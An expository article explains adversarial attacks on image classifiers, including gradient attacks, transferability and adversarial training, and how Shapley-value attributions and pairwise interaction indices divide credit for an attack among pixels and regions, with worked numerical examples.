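# Explaining adversarial attacks by feature attributions and pairwise interactions

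## Adversarial examples and the Shapley value

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the usual demonstration, an attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to the image classifier GoogLeNet with changes about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

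The perturbation may change every pixel at once, and an observer sees only its total effect. One line of research tries to divide up that effect. Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel, region or word contributed to the error, and interaction measures estimate how much those contributions depended on one another. Most of this work uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of players earned together.

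### Scores, margins and the size of a perturbation

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class it can name. The class with the highest score is its answer. (A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities, but it leaves their order alone.) Write h_y(x) for the score of the true class y. The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class:

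$$\max_{y' \neq y} h_{y'}(x) - h_y(x)$$

If a classifier gives the true class "cat" a score of 9 and its strongest rival "fox" a score of 5, the margin (the rival's score minus the true class's) is −4, and the classifier is correct. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and the attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive.

That describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand, and the margin becomes the target class's score minus the true class's score. A positive margin then shows only that the target outscores the true class. The model predicts the target only if the target also outscores every other class.

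Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on how it is measured. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit can therefore allow a few large changes, while an L∞ limit rules them out but allows any number of small ones. For example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks, uses images of 224 × 224 pixels and caps the L∞ norm at 16/255. With three colour values per pixel, each image holds 150,528 numbers, and the attacker may change each of them by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Changing every value by the full allowance gives an L2 norm of about 24. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but that change is almost sixteen times the L∞ limit.

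Some attackers fix the limit on the perturbation δ and try to maximize the model's error within it. Others search for the smallest δ that makes the attack succeed, and its norm measures how much the attack must change the input.

### Gradient attacks, transfer and adversarial training

Most attacks in this literature follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it grows as the probability the model assigns to the true class falls. The gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply. An attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attacker) can compute this gradient quickly.

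The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step: it moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss. A multi-step attack takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one such method, projected gradient descent, the standard test of robustness in their work. Its update is

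$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α the step size, L the loss and θ the model's parameters. Π moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. Recomputing the direction at each step helps because the loss surface is curved, so the direction that looked best at the clean image may be a poor one halfway along. When Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 1,000 images, the single-step attack succeeded on 49.2% and a ten-step version on 99.6%.

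Those figures are for the model whose gradients the attacker used. Transferability is how well a perturbation made on one model, the source, fools another model, the target. (A target model is unrelated to a target class.) Transfer worries security researchers because the attacker needs no access to the target. The same ten-step perturbations fooled a second network, VGG-16, only 36.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the single-step ones, which reversed their ranking on the source. The extra steps may fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the source, but the number of steps can't fully explain the weaker transfer. A ten-step attack with momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward into each new step, reached 99.9% on the source and 57.9% on VGG-16.

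Adversarial training is the matching defence. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker picks the worst perturbation from the allowed set Δ, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the resulting average loss over the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits and their adversarially trained one 17.9%, though both numbers come from the same single-step attack used in training. The stronger multi-step attacks of Mądry and colleagues left their best network with 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,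 and with more than 64% when the attacks were generated on another model. On the easier MNIST, the corresponding figures were above 89% and above 95%. Adversarial training makes networks much more resistant to attack, but in 2017 that resistance was still far from complete on photographs.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to linear, whereas early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output changes by about 10.5. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*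 (2019) reports evidence against this account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, but clean images and their attacked versions were in different regions, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict form of the argument, but a looser form may survive, since a function can bend often and still increase steadily.

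A second answer is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people and flip under tiny perturbations. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a fresh model trained on these images still classified unaltered test images well, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar patterns.

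The same paper concedes in a footnote that adversarial examples may have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights, rather than a feature of the data, "adversarial bugs". In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) examine superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small synthetic networks, gradient-based attacks closely matched those predicted from this overlap, and transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements converged. They describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and leaves open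 the possibility that superposition is the main cause, based on experiments with toy models and one standard image network. The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that, on a synthetic dataset whose robust and non-robust features were known in advance, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the non-robust ones, leaving fewer features to overlap.

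The work discussed so far concerns why models are vulnerable in general. Attribution methods start from one image and one successful perturbation, to find which parts of the perturbation make the attack succeed and whether they act alone or together. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes its project from the older question in this way. Even if an attack exploits a non-robust feature, it could still be unclear whether the attacker needed twenty pixels acting together or could have succeeded with any three of them.

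### Sharing out the credit

Suppose an attacker perturbs two small blocks of pixels in the cat photograph, one on the ear and one in the background. Each block is a perturbation unit that can be present or absent, so there are four possible images. When a unit is absent, its clean pixels stay in place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) treats these units as players in a game. For any set S of units, the coalition value v(S) is the margin when only the units in S are present.

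| Units present | Margin v(S) | Gain over the clean image | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0 | no |
| unit 1 | −3 | 1 | no |
| unit 2 | −3 | 1 | no |
| units 1 and 2 | +2 | 6 | yes |

The 6 points of margin must be divided between the two units. Crediting each unit with its effect alone accounts for only 2 points. Crediting each with the points lost when it is removed from the attack gives 5 points each, or 10 in total, which is too many. The problem is that a unit's contribution depends on the order in which the units are added. Unit 1 adds 1 point if it is added first and 5 if it is added second.

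Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, was to average over all the orders in which the players could arrive. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, he described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a set N of n players the formula is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad p(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

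The sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i, and the bracket is what i adds on joining S. The weight p(S) is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can line up among themselves in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − 1 − |S|)! ways. With two units both weights equal 1/2, so

$$\phi(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-3-(-4)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[2-(-3)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5 = 3$$

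The same calculation gives unit 2 a value of 3. With three units, the weights are no longer equal. A unit's contribution counts for 1/3 when it joins the empty set, 1/6 when it joins each of the other units alone, and 1/3 when it joins both.

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅). Here 3 + 3 = 2 − (−4).
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them get equal shares.
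- **Dummy.** A player who adds the same amount whoever else is present gets exactly that amount. A unit that never moves the margin gets 0.
- **Linearity.** If the value of a game is the sum of the values of two other games, so are the shares. In a targeted attack, a unit's share in the margin is therefore its share in the rise of the target class's score plus its share in the fall of the true class's score.

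The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Shapley value*, lists three because it combines efficiency and the treatment of idle players into one. The Banzhaf value averages the same added amounts but weights every set equally, at 1/4 each in the three-unit case. It satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry but not efficiency, so its shares need not add up to the total.

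Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the uniqueness result as solid theoretical support for the Shapley value, and prefer it to a plain gradient because a gradient measures a pixel's influence in only one context, while the Shapley value averages over every context. Critics dispute whether the axioms suit the explanation of models at all. The number of model evaluations required doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to 1,048,576 for twenty. Researchers therefore group pixels into blocks or regions and estimate the average from a sample of sets.

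### What equal shares leave out

In the cat example, efficiency and symmetry alone determine the answer. There are 6 points to divide between two interchangeable units, so each must get 3, whatever the middle rows of the table contain.

Two different changes to those rows would leave the Shapley values at 3 and 3. If either unit alone had brought the margin to −1, each would add 3 points whether it came first or second, and the two would work independently. If either unit alone had brought the margin to +1, the first to arrive would add 5 points and the second only 1, so the units would largely duplicate each other.

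The difference matters for defending the model. In the original attack, restoring the clean pixels of one block drops the margin to −3 and corrects the classifier, but in the last version it leaves the margin at +1 and the classifier still wrong. Although the average of 3 is correct in all three cases, it doesn't show whether a unit needs its partner to have an effect, acts independently of it, or duplicates its effect.

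Game theorists noticed this gap long before anyone applied the Shapley value to adversarial attacks. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens pointed out that two players may each be worth little alone but a great deal together. A value that averages each player's added worth does not explain why a player's share is large. They therefore used the surplus that a pair earns beyond the sum of the players' separate gains. This surplus is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 in the cat example, 0 for the independent units and −4 for the duplicates, so it distinguishes the three attacks, which the Shapley values could not. With more than two players, the surplus can depend on which others are present, so they averaged it over those contexts to obtain an interaction index for the pair. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory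 had measured interaction before.

From 2020 on, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied this idea to adversarial attacks. Wang, Ren and colleagues used interactions between perturbation units to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Wang, Lin and colleagues used Shapley values to find the regions that let an attack succeed with a smaller perturbation, and interactions to find groups of pixels that act together. By 2021 the group had also applied game-theoretic interactions to language models, generalization and adversarial robustness. The group produced many of the definitions in this field and ran many of the first experiments on them.

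## What it means for a pixel or region to contribute to an attack

The Shapley value divides a total among the regions, and the coalition value v(S) defines that total, so a region's share depends on the choice of game. Researchers explain attacks with at least two games besides the one in the cat example. All of these games produce maps that mark some regions of the image as important, and the maps look much alike but measure different things.

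### Three games on one image

In attack-cost attribution, the players are regions of the image, and the attacker starts afresh for every coalition. The attacker may change pixels only in the regions in S, which count as open. The cost of S is the size of the smallest perturbation that still succeeds:

$$\mathrm{cost}(S) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ fools the model and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every pixel } i \text{ outside } S$$

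Regions outside a coalition S keep their clean pixels. Allowing the attack to perturb more regions should lower its cost, so the natural value of S is the reduction in cost, cost(∅) − cost(S).

Perturbation attribution, the game from the cat example, starts from one finished perturbation δ and never re-optimises it. The players are the perturbation units, and v(S) is the margin at x + δ_S, where δ_S keeps the changes made by the units in S and sets all others to zero.

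Input attribution is a common way to explain any prediction, on a clean or attacked image. Its players are features of the image itself. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and a baseline, such as black or grey, replaces the rest. To study an attack, a researcher computes the attributions for x and x + δ and compares the two maps.

| | Players | Coalition value v(S) | What absence means | What the shares add up to |
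|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-cost attribution | regions of the image | cost(∅) − cost(S) | the attacker may not touch the region | the saving from opening the whole image |
| Perturbation attribution | units of one fixed δ | margin at x + δ_S | the unit's change is zero | the rise in the margin due to δ |
| Input attribution | features of the image | output with only S visible | a baseline replaces the feature | the output minus the output on the baseline image |

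An invented model shows how far the three can diverge. The cat photograph has two regions, an ear of brightness 2 and a background of brightness 4, on a scale from 0 to 20. The margin of "fox" over "cat" is

$$m = \text{ear} \times \text{background} - 24$$

On the clean photograph the margin is 8 − 24 = −16, so the classifier is right. An attacker who can't touch the cat hangs a brighter sheet behind it, which raises the background from 4 to 13. The margin becomes 26 − 24 = +2, so the attack succeeds.

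For attack-cost attribution, we use the L∞ norm of the attacker's change, ignoring the tiny extra amount that lifts the margin above zero. With only the ear open, the attacker must raise it from 2 to 6, a change of 4. With only the background open, the attacker must raise it from 4 to 12, a change of 8. With both open, raising each by 2 is enough, so the norm is 2. If an attacker who may touch neither can instead change a border around the photograph, with a norm of 10, then opening the ear alone reduces the norm by 6, opening the background alone reduces it by 2, and opening both reduces it by 8. The Shapley values are therefore 6 for the ear and 2 for the background.

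In the perturbation game, the ear's change is zero, so the background gets all 18 points of the rise from −16 to +2. Input attribution with black (brightness 0) as the baseline splits the product equally between the two regions, because masking either one makes the product zero. Each region gets 4 on the clean photograph and 13 on the attacked one, a rise of 9.

| Measure | Ear | Background | Ranked higher |
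|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-cost attribution | 6 | 2 | ear |
| Perturbation attribution | 0 | 18 | background |
| Change in input attribution | +9 | +9 | neither |

These results are all correct. Changing the ear would fool this model with the smallest perturbation, but this attacker changed only the background, which caused the attack's entire effect. The ear's input attribution rose although none of its pixels changed, because hiding the ear now removes a product of 26 instead of 8. Half of that third map would therefore be wrong if read as a record of where the attacker acted.

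The last two rows divide the same 18 points. If the margin were a sum of separate terms, one for each region, the two rows would agree exactly, because hiding one region would not change another's contribution. Where they disagree, the model must be combining the regions non-additively.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) defined the attack cost of a set of pixels to evaluate explanations of ordinary predictions rather than of attacks. It used restricted attacks instead of masking, because a black baseline favours bright pixels and can make an explanation miss a dark-coloured dog. If an explanation has found the relevant pixels, a small perturbation confined to them should change the prediction, while a perturbation confined to all the other pixels should have to be large. The two tests correspond to the extreme terms in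 the Shapley average for attack cost, which are the reduction in attack cost from allowing a region to be perturbed when all the others are fixed, and the reduction when all the others can already be perturbed. The remaining terms cover cases where only some of the other regions can be perturbed, which the two tests don't cover.

### Gradients as a cheaper measure

Every coalition in the attack-cost game requires a complete attack. A gradient requires one pass backwards through the network and gives every pixel a number, so it is a tempting substitute. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack around such a measure, the adversarial saliency map. For each pixel i and each class j, they compute how fast the class's output F_j changes as the pixel brightens. For an attacker who wants the target class t and works by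 brightening pixels, the map is

$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ or } \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it would raise the model's output for the target class and lower the sum of its outputs for the other classes. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the scores and repeats until the model predicts the target class or the attack reaches a limit. On MNIST, it succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

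Very few single pixels passed both conditions, so the attack searches for pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target but 0.1 for the other classes together, which disqualifies it. A second pixel has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others, so it fails too. The derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes, with a score of 26.55. Because the pair's derivatives are plain sums, this score doesn't show that the two pixels cooperate. The pair scores more than its pixels do separately because the rule sets the scores of disqualified pixels to zero, and this would happen even in a perfectly linear model, where no pixel's effect depends on another's.

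A gradient also describes the network's behavior only near one input. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative spikes in that range and is small wherever either input is close to 0. A saliency map computed at (1, 0) would therefore give the second input a low score, although that input alone decides whether the answer is 0 or 1. The low score is useful to an attacker, since a point far from the threshold is a bad place to start, but it is misleading as a measure of how much the input matters to the network.

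Wang, Lin and colleagues prefer the Shapley value to a gradient for this reason, but their estimate of perturbation attribution also uses gradients, taken in many contexts. They divide each pixel's change into K equal slices and treat each slice as a player. They approximate each slice's contribution as its size times the gradient of the margin at a random partial perturbation. With T samples for each coalition size, the computation for all n pixels grows in proportion to nKT instead of doubling with each added pixel, and the shares still add up to the total.

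However, the slicing produces a different game. When K is large, almost any random selection of slices leaves every pixel at about the same fraction of its full change. The estimate then approaches an average of gradients along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one, and no longer reflects coalitions in which some pixels are fully changed and others are untouched. Suppose the margin grows with the square of one pixel's change times another pixel's change. The Shapley value of the original game gives the two pixels equal shares, because neither has any effect without the other. The average along the line gives the squared pixel two thirds of the credit. The method is therefore less sensitive to context than a single gradient, but it doesn't necessarily approximate the quantity that the four axioms uniquely determine.

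Gradient maps also depend heavily on how the network was trained. Earlier experiments found them noisy on ordinary networks and sparse on adversarially trained ones, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces the sparsity to an implicit penalty in adversarial training. To a first approximation, the worst perturbation within an L∞ limit ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against such perturbations therefore resembles penalizing that sum, which tends to push many entries to zero. A sparse map on an adversarially trained network may result from this penalty, so it is weak evidence that an attacker has fewer places to choose from.

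### Sparse attacks as explanations

Another approach constrains the attack itself. If the attacker must pay for every region touched, the perturbation should shrink to the regions that matter, and its location can serve as the explanation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divide the image into blocks g and minimise

$$f(x+\delta, t) + \gamma \|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau \sum_{g} \|\delta_g\|_2$$

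subject to limits on the pixel values. The term f is large while the target class t is losing, and γ and τ set the price of total size and of spread. The norms in the last sum are not squared, and this is what empties blocks. A squared penalty becomes negligible as a change shrinks, so faint changes are almost free. With the unsquared norm, each update shortens a block's change by a fixed amount and erases the block if its change was smaller than that.

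Xu and colleagues compared their structured attack with that of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which looks for the smallest successful L2 perturbation and may use the whole image. Both attacks succeeded every time when the target classes were chosen randomly. On CIFAR-10, the structured attack changed 487 values on average, compared with C&W's 2,956, and its L2 norm was almost the same (0.353 and 0.347). On ImageNet's larger photographs, it changed 52,328 values, compared with C&W's 263,140, but its L2 norm was 56% larger and its largest single change was two and a half times as big. Xu and colleagues claim that the structured attack finds "minimally sufficient regions" without extra distortion, but these results support that claim much better for the small images than for the large ones.

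They also deleted the smallest changes from the C&W perturbations until these altered as few pixels as the structured ones, and only 6.7% still worked. The C&W perturbations had relied on those small changes, but the structured attack succeeded without them. A pixel can therefore be essential to one perturbation but unnecessary for an attacker who chooses a different one. Perturbation attribution measures a pixel's part in the existing perturbation, whereas attack-cost attribution takes into account that the attacker could choose another.

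To test whether the structured perturbations were easier to interpret, Xu and colleagues used class activation maps, which highlight the regions that matter most for a class. Their score is the L2 norm of the perturbation inside the highlighted region divided by the norm of the whole perturbation. Over 500 ImageNet examples, it averaged 0.65 for C&W and 0.77 for the structured attack. Squaring these averages gives the share of the squared perturbation inside the region, roughly 42% and 59%. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would also score 0.65 if the region covered 42% of it. When they marked the region with an adversarial saliency map instead, they conceded that the gain over C&W looked small. Both versions of the score measure agreement between a perturbation and a heat map, which can't show that the changes inside the region caused the error.

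Later attacks count the altered blocks more directly. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) puts a price on the number of blocks with any change at all. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth stand-in for that count. A block whose squared changes sum to q pays

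$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{q}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

As σ shrinks, the penalty for altering any block approaches 1, however small the change. The blocks overlap, so the altered region can take different positions and shapes instead of following a fixed grid. They report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and argue that the altered regions are the ones critical to the network. For robust networks, they also present the result as a counterfactual explanation, a minimal meaningful change that would have led the model to a different answer.

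A sparse attack finds one set of regions that is enough to fool the model, but other sets may also be enough. In the invented cat model, an attack with a heavy penalty on each region changed would brighten only the ear. The resulting map would leave the background blank, although changing the background alone would also fool the model, at twice the attack cost. Attack-cost attribution still gives the background a quarter of the saving. The sparse map also depends on the block size and the weight τ, both of which the researcher chooses.

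### Measuring the attack cost region by region

Wang, Lin and colleagues calculated attack costs on real images, dividing each into an 8 × 8 grid of 64 regions. In the empty coalition every region is locked, so no attack is possible and cost(∅) is undefined. They therefore enlarged the image by a sixth in width and height and defined cost(∅) as the size of an attack confined to the added border. The border is fairly large, with about 36% of the original image's area. In their supplement, they varied the border and the grid and judged the effect by eye on a few bird images. They found that these changes altered the attribution maps less than the attributions differed from perturbation magnitudes.

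The 64 regions form about 18 billion billion coalitions, and each requires its own attack, so they tested only a sample. They used C&W for L2 attacks and the basic iterative method (BIM), a multi-step gradient attack, for L∞ attacks. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and the datasets were CelebA (faces), CUB200-2011 (bird species), Pascal VOC 2012 (everyday objects) and Stanford Dogs. All the attacks were targeted. On Pascal VOC, for instance, the attacker tried to make the network classify the image as a bird, and on CelebA to reverse its prediction of an attribute such as smiling.

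The L2 perturbations were usually strongest in the regions with high attributions, but the L∞ perturbations were not. On one photograph of a girl, the L∞ perturbation covered the whole image evenly while the attributions concentrated on her face. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so an attacker has no reason to change the other pixels less. The magnitude of an L∞ perturbation therefore indicates very little about which regions contribute most to the attack, and the attributions add this information, which a picture of δ would miss.

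The main finding is that the L2 and L∞ attacks had similar attribution maps despite their dissimilar perturbations. To measure this, Wang, Lin and colleagues rescaled each map so that its lowest region was 0 and its highest 1. They then divided the sum of the smaller values, region by region, by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_r \min(a_r, b_r)}{\sum_r \max(a_r, b_r)}$$

Identical maps score 1. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the score for the two attribution maps, and the second is the score for the two maps of perturbation magnitude. Each is a mean over 10 samples, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.09 for the attribution maps and 0.05 to 0.19 for the magnitude maps.

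| Network | CelebA | CUB200-2011 | Pascal VOC | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.749 / 0.668 | 0.729 / 0.526 | 0.743 / 0.577 | 0.739 / 0.567 |
| VGG-16 | 0.718 / 0.534 | 0.681 / 0.543 | 0.685 / 0.474 | 0.742 / 0.488 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.762 / 0.497 | 0.713 / 0.552 | 0.718 / 0.540 | 0.707 / 0.550 |

The attribution maps agree better than the magnitude maps in all twelve cells, with averages of about 0.72 and 0.54. To judge those numbers, one needs to know what unrelated maps would score. Suppose that the values a and b in each region are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The smaller one exceeds a level t only if both do, so

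$$E[\min(a,b)] = \int_0^1 (1-t)^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad E[\max(a,b)] = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The second result follows because the smaller and larger values add up to a + b, which averages 1. The overlap between unrelated maps is therefore near 1/2 when there are many regions. With 64 regions, the overlap for a single unrelated pair would typically be within about 0.04 of 1/2. Compared with this baseline, the magnitude maps are barely related, and the attribution maps agree moderately, with an overlap a little under halfway between that of unrelated maps and that of identical maps.

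The overlap expected by chance depends on how the values are distributed. If most regions in two unrelated maps had values between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected overlap would be 5/7, or 0.71, which is about what the experiment found. Wang, Lin and colleagues also cropped every image to its object, so two maps could agree just because both have high values in the middle of the picture. Shuffling the regions of one map, or comparing maps from different images, would give a better baseline than the uniform one.

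The sign of the attributions also affects the overlap score, though it is harmless for a single map. In the printed formula, the shares add up to cost(Λ) − cost(∅), where Λ is the set of all regions. Opening the whole image to the attack lowers the cost, so this total is negative and helpful regions get negative values. The colour maps use the opposite convention, in which a positive value means a fall in cost, as in the definition of v(S) above. Suppose two maps each have eight regions at 1 and 56 at 0, and share one of the eight, as chance would predict. They score 1/15, or 0.07. With the signs reversed, each map has 56 regions at 1, and the same pair scores 49/63, or 0.78. It is unclear from the formula and the colour maps which convention the published scores follow, so part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.54 could come from how the score is calculated.

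A successful attack shows that a perturbation of its size is enough, but a smaller one may exist, so every measured size is an upper bound on the true minimum. The average region accounts for only 1/64 of the total reduction in perturbation size, and an error of a few per cent in a single attack can be larger than that. Sampling more coalitions averages out random errors, but it doesn't help if the attack does systematically worse when it can perturb only a few regions.

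The blue regions in the published maps, which mark negative attributions, suggest that such errors may have occurred. If the border stays open throughout, opening a region can never raise the true minimum perturbation size, because the attacker can leave that region alone, so every exact attribution would be zero or positive. If the border closes as soon as the first region opens, that first step can raise the minimum, but it carries only 1/64 of the weight in a region's average. The negative values must therefore come from the treatment of the border or from attacks that missed the minimum. Wang, Lin and colleagues report neither how many coalitions they sampled nor how they minimised the size of the BIM perturbations, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

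Verification methods give a lower bound on the minimum by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed. Hsieh and colleagues considered them for their restricted attacks but chose projected gradient descent, because verification was too slow and often gave much looser estimates. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses verification in a binary search for the minimum distance. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the resulting attribution method, EVA, is the only one guaranteed to cover the entire set of possible perturbations. However, the full verification procedure ran only on MNIST, with a reduced version for CIFAR-10 and a hybrid one for ImageNet.

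Wang, Lin and colleagues also compared attack-cost and perturbation attributions for the same images. The important regions were usually similar. For example, all the maps highlighted a dog's head in one image and a horse's body in another. For an image of a potted plant, however, the L2 cost map, the L∞ cost map and the perturbation map highlighted different regions. They compared the maps only by eye, so it is still unknown how often the measures disagree on real images.

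## Pairwise interactions between perturbed pixels

The surplus that two units earn beyond their separate gains shows whether they depend on each other. With three or more units, this surplus can vary with which other units are present. Suppose an attacker perturbs three blocks of the cat photograph, and the margin rises above its clean value by these amounts:

| Units present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
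|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in margin | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

When unit 3 is absent, units 1 and 2 partly duplicate each other. Each adds 3 points alone, but together they add only 4, a surplus of −2. When unit 3 is present, each still adds 3 points without the other, but together they add 10, a surplus of +4.

### The interaction index

The interaction index for pairs, for which Grabisch and Roubens gave an axiomatic basis, averages the surplus over all such contexts:

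$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v_{ij}(S) - v_i(S) - v_j(S) + v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. In the bracket, v_ij(S) is the coalition value of S with both i and j added, v_i(S) and v_j(S) are its values with only i or only j added, and v(S) is its value with neither. The bracket is therefore the pair's surplus when the units in S are already present. The fraction gives every context size, from no other units to all n − 2 of them, the same total weight of 1/(n − 1), and splits that weight equally among the contexts of that size. With two units the only context is the empty one, so the index in the first cat example is simply the pair's surplus of 4. With three units, each pair has two contexts, and

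$$I_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 1$$

The other two pairs both have an index of 3. Their surplus is 0 when the remaining unit is absent and 6 when it is present.

Reordering the terms in the bracket gives a second way to read the index:

$$\big[v_{ij}(S) - v_j(S)\big] - \big[v_i(S) - v(S)\big]$$

This is what unit i adds when j is present, minus what it adds when j is absent. The weights are the Shapley weights for a game with n − 1 players, so the index equals i's Shapley value when j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. In the three-unit attack, when unit 2 is always present, unit 1 adds 1 or 7 points depending on unit 3, for an average of 4. When unit 2 is always absent, unit 1 adds 3 points whether or not unit 3 is present. The difference is 1, as before. For the first cat example, the same calculation gives 5 − 1 = 4. Exchanging i and j leaves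 the formula unchanged, so each unit changes the other's Shapley value by the same amount.

Wang, Ren and colleagues start from a third form and prove that it agrees with the second. They merge i and j into one player, so that both are present or both are absent, and subtract from its Shapley value the values that i and j each have when the other is missing. Units 1 and 2 together add 4 points without unit 3 and 10 points with it, so the merged player's Shapley value is the average, 7. Each unit has a value of 3 when the other is missing, so the interaction is again 7 − 3 − 3 = 1.

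### Positive, negative and zero

A positive index means that each unit adds more, on average, when the other is present. Wang, Ren and colleagues call this cooperation and call a negative index conflict. The term "conflict" can mislead, because two units with a negative index may both help the attack. In the duplicate version of the first cat example, the index is −4, although neither unit ever lowers the margin.

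An index of zero may mean that two units act independently, or that their surpluses in different contexts cancel. For example, if the three units in the table gained 8 points together instead of 10, the surplus of units 1 and 2 would be −2 without unit 3 and +2 with it, so their index would be 0 even though they depend on each other in both contexts.

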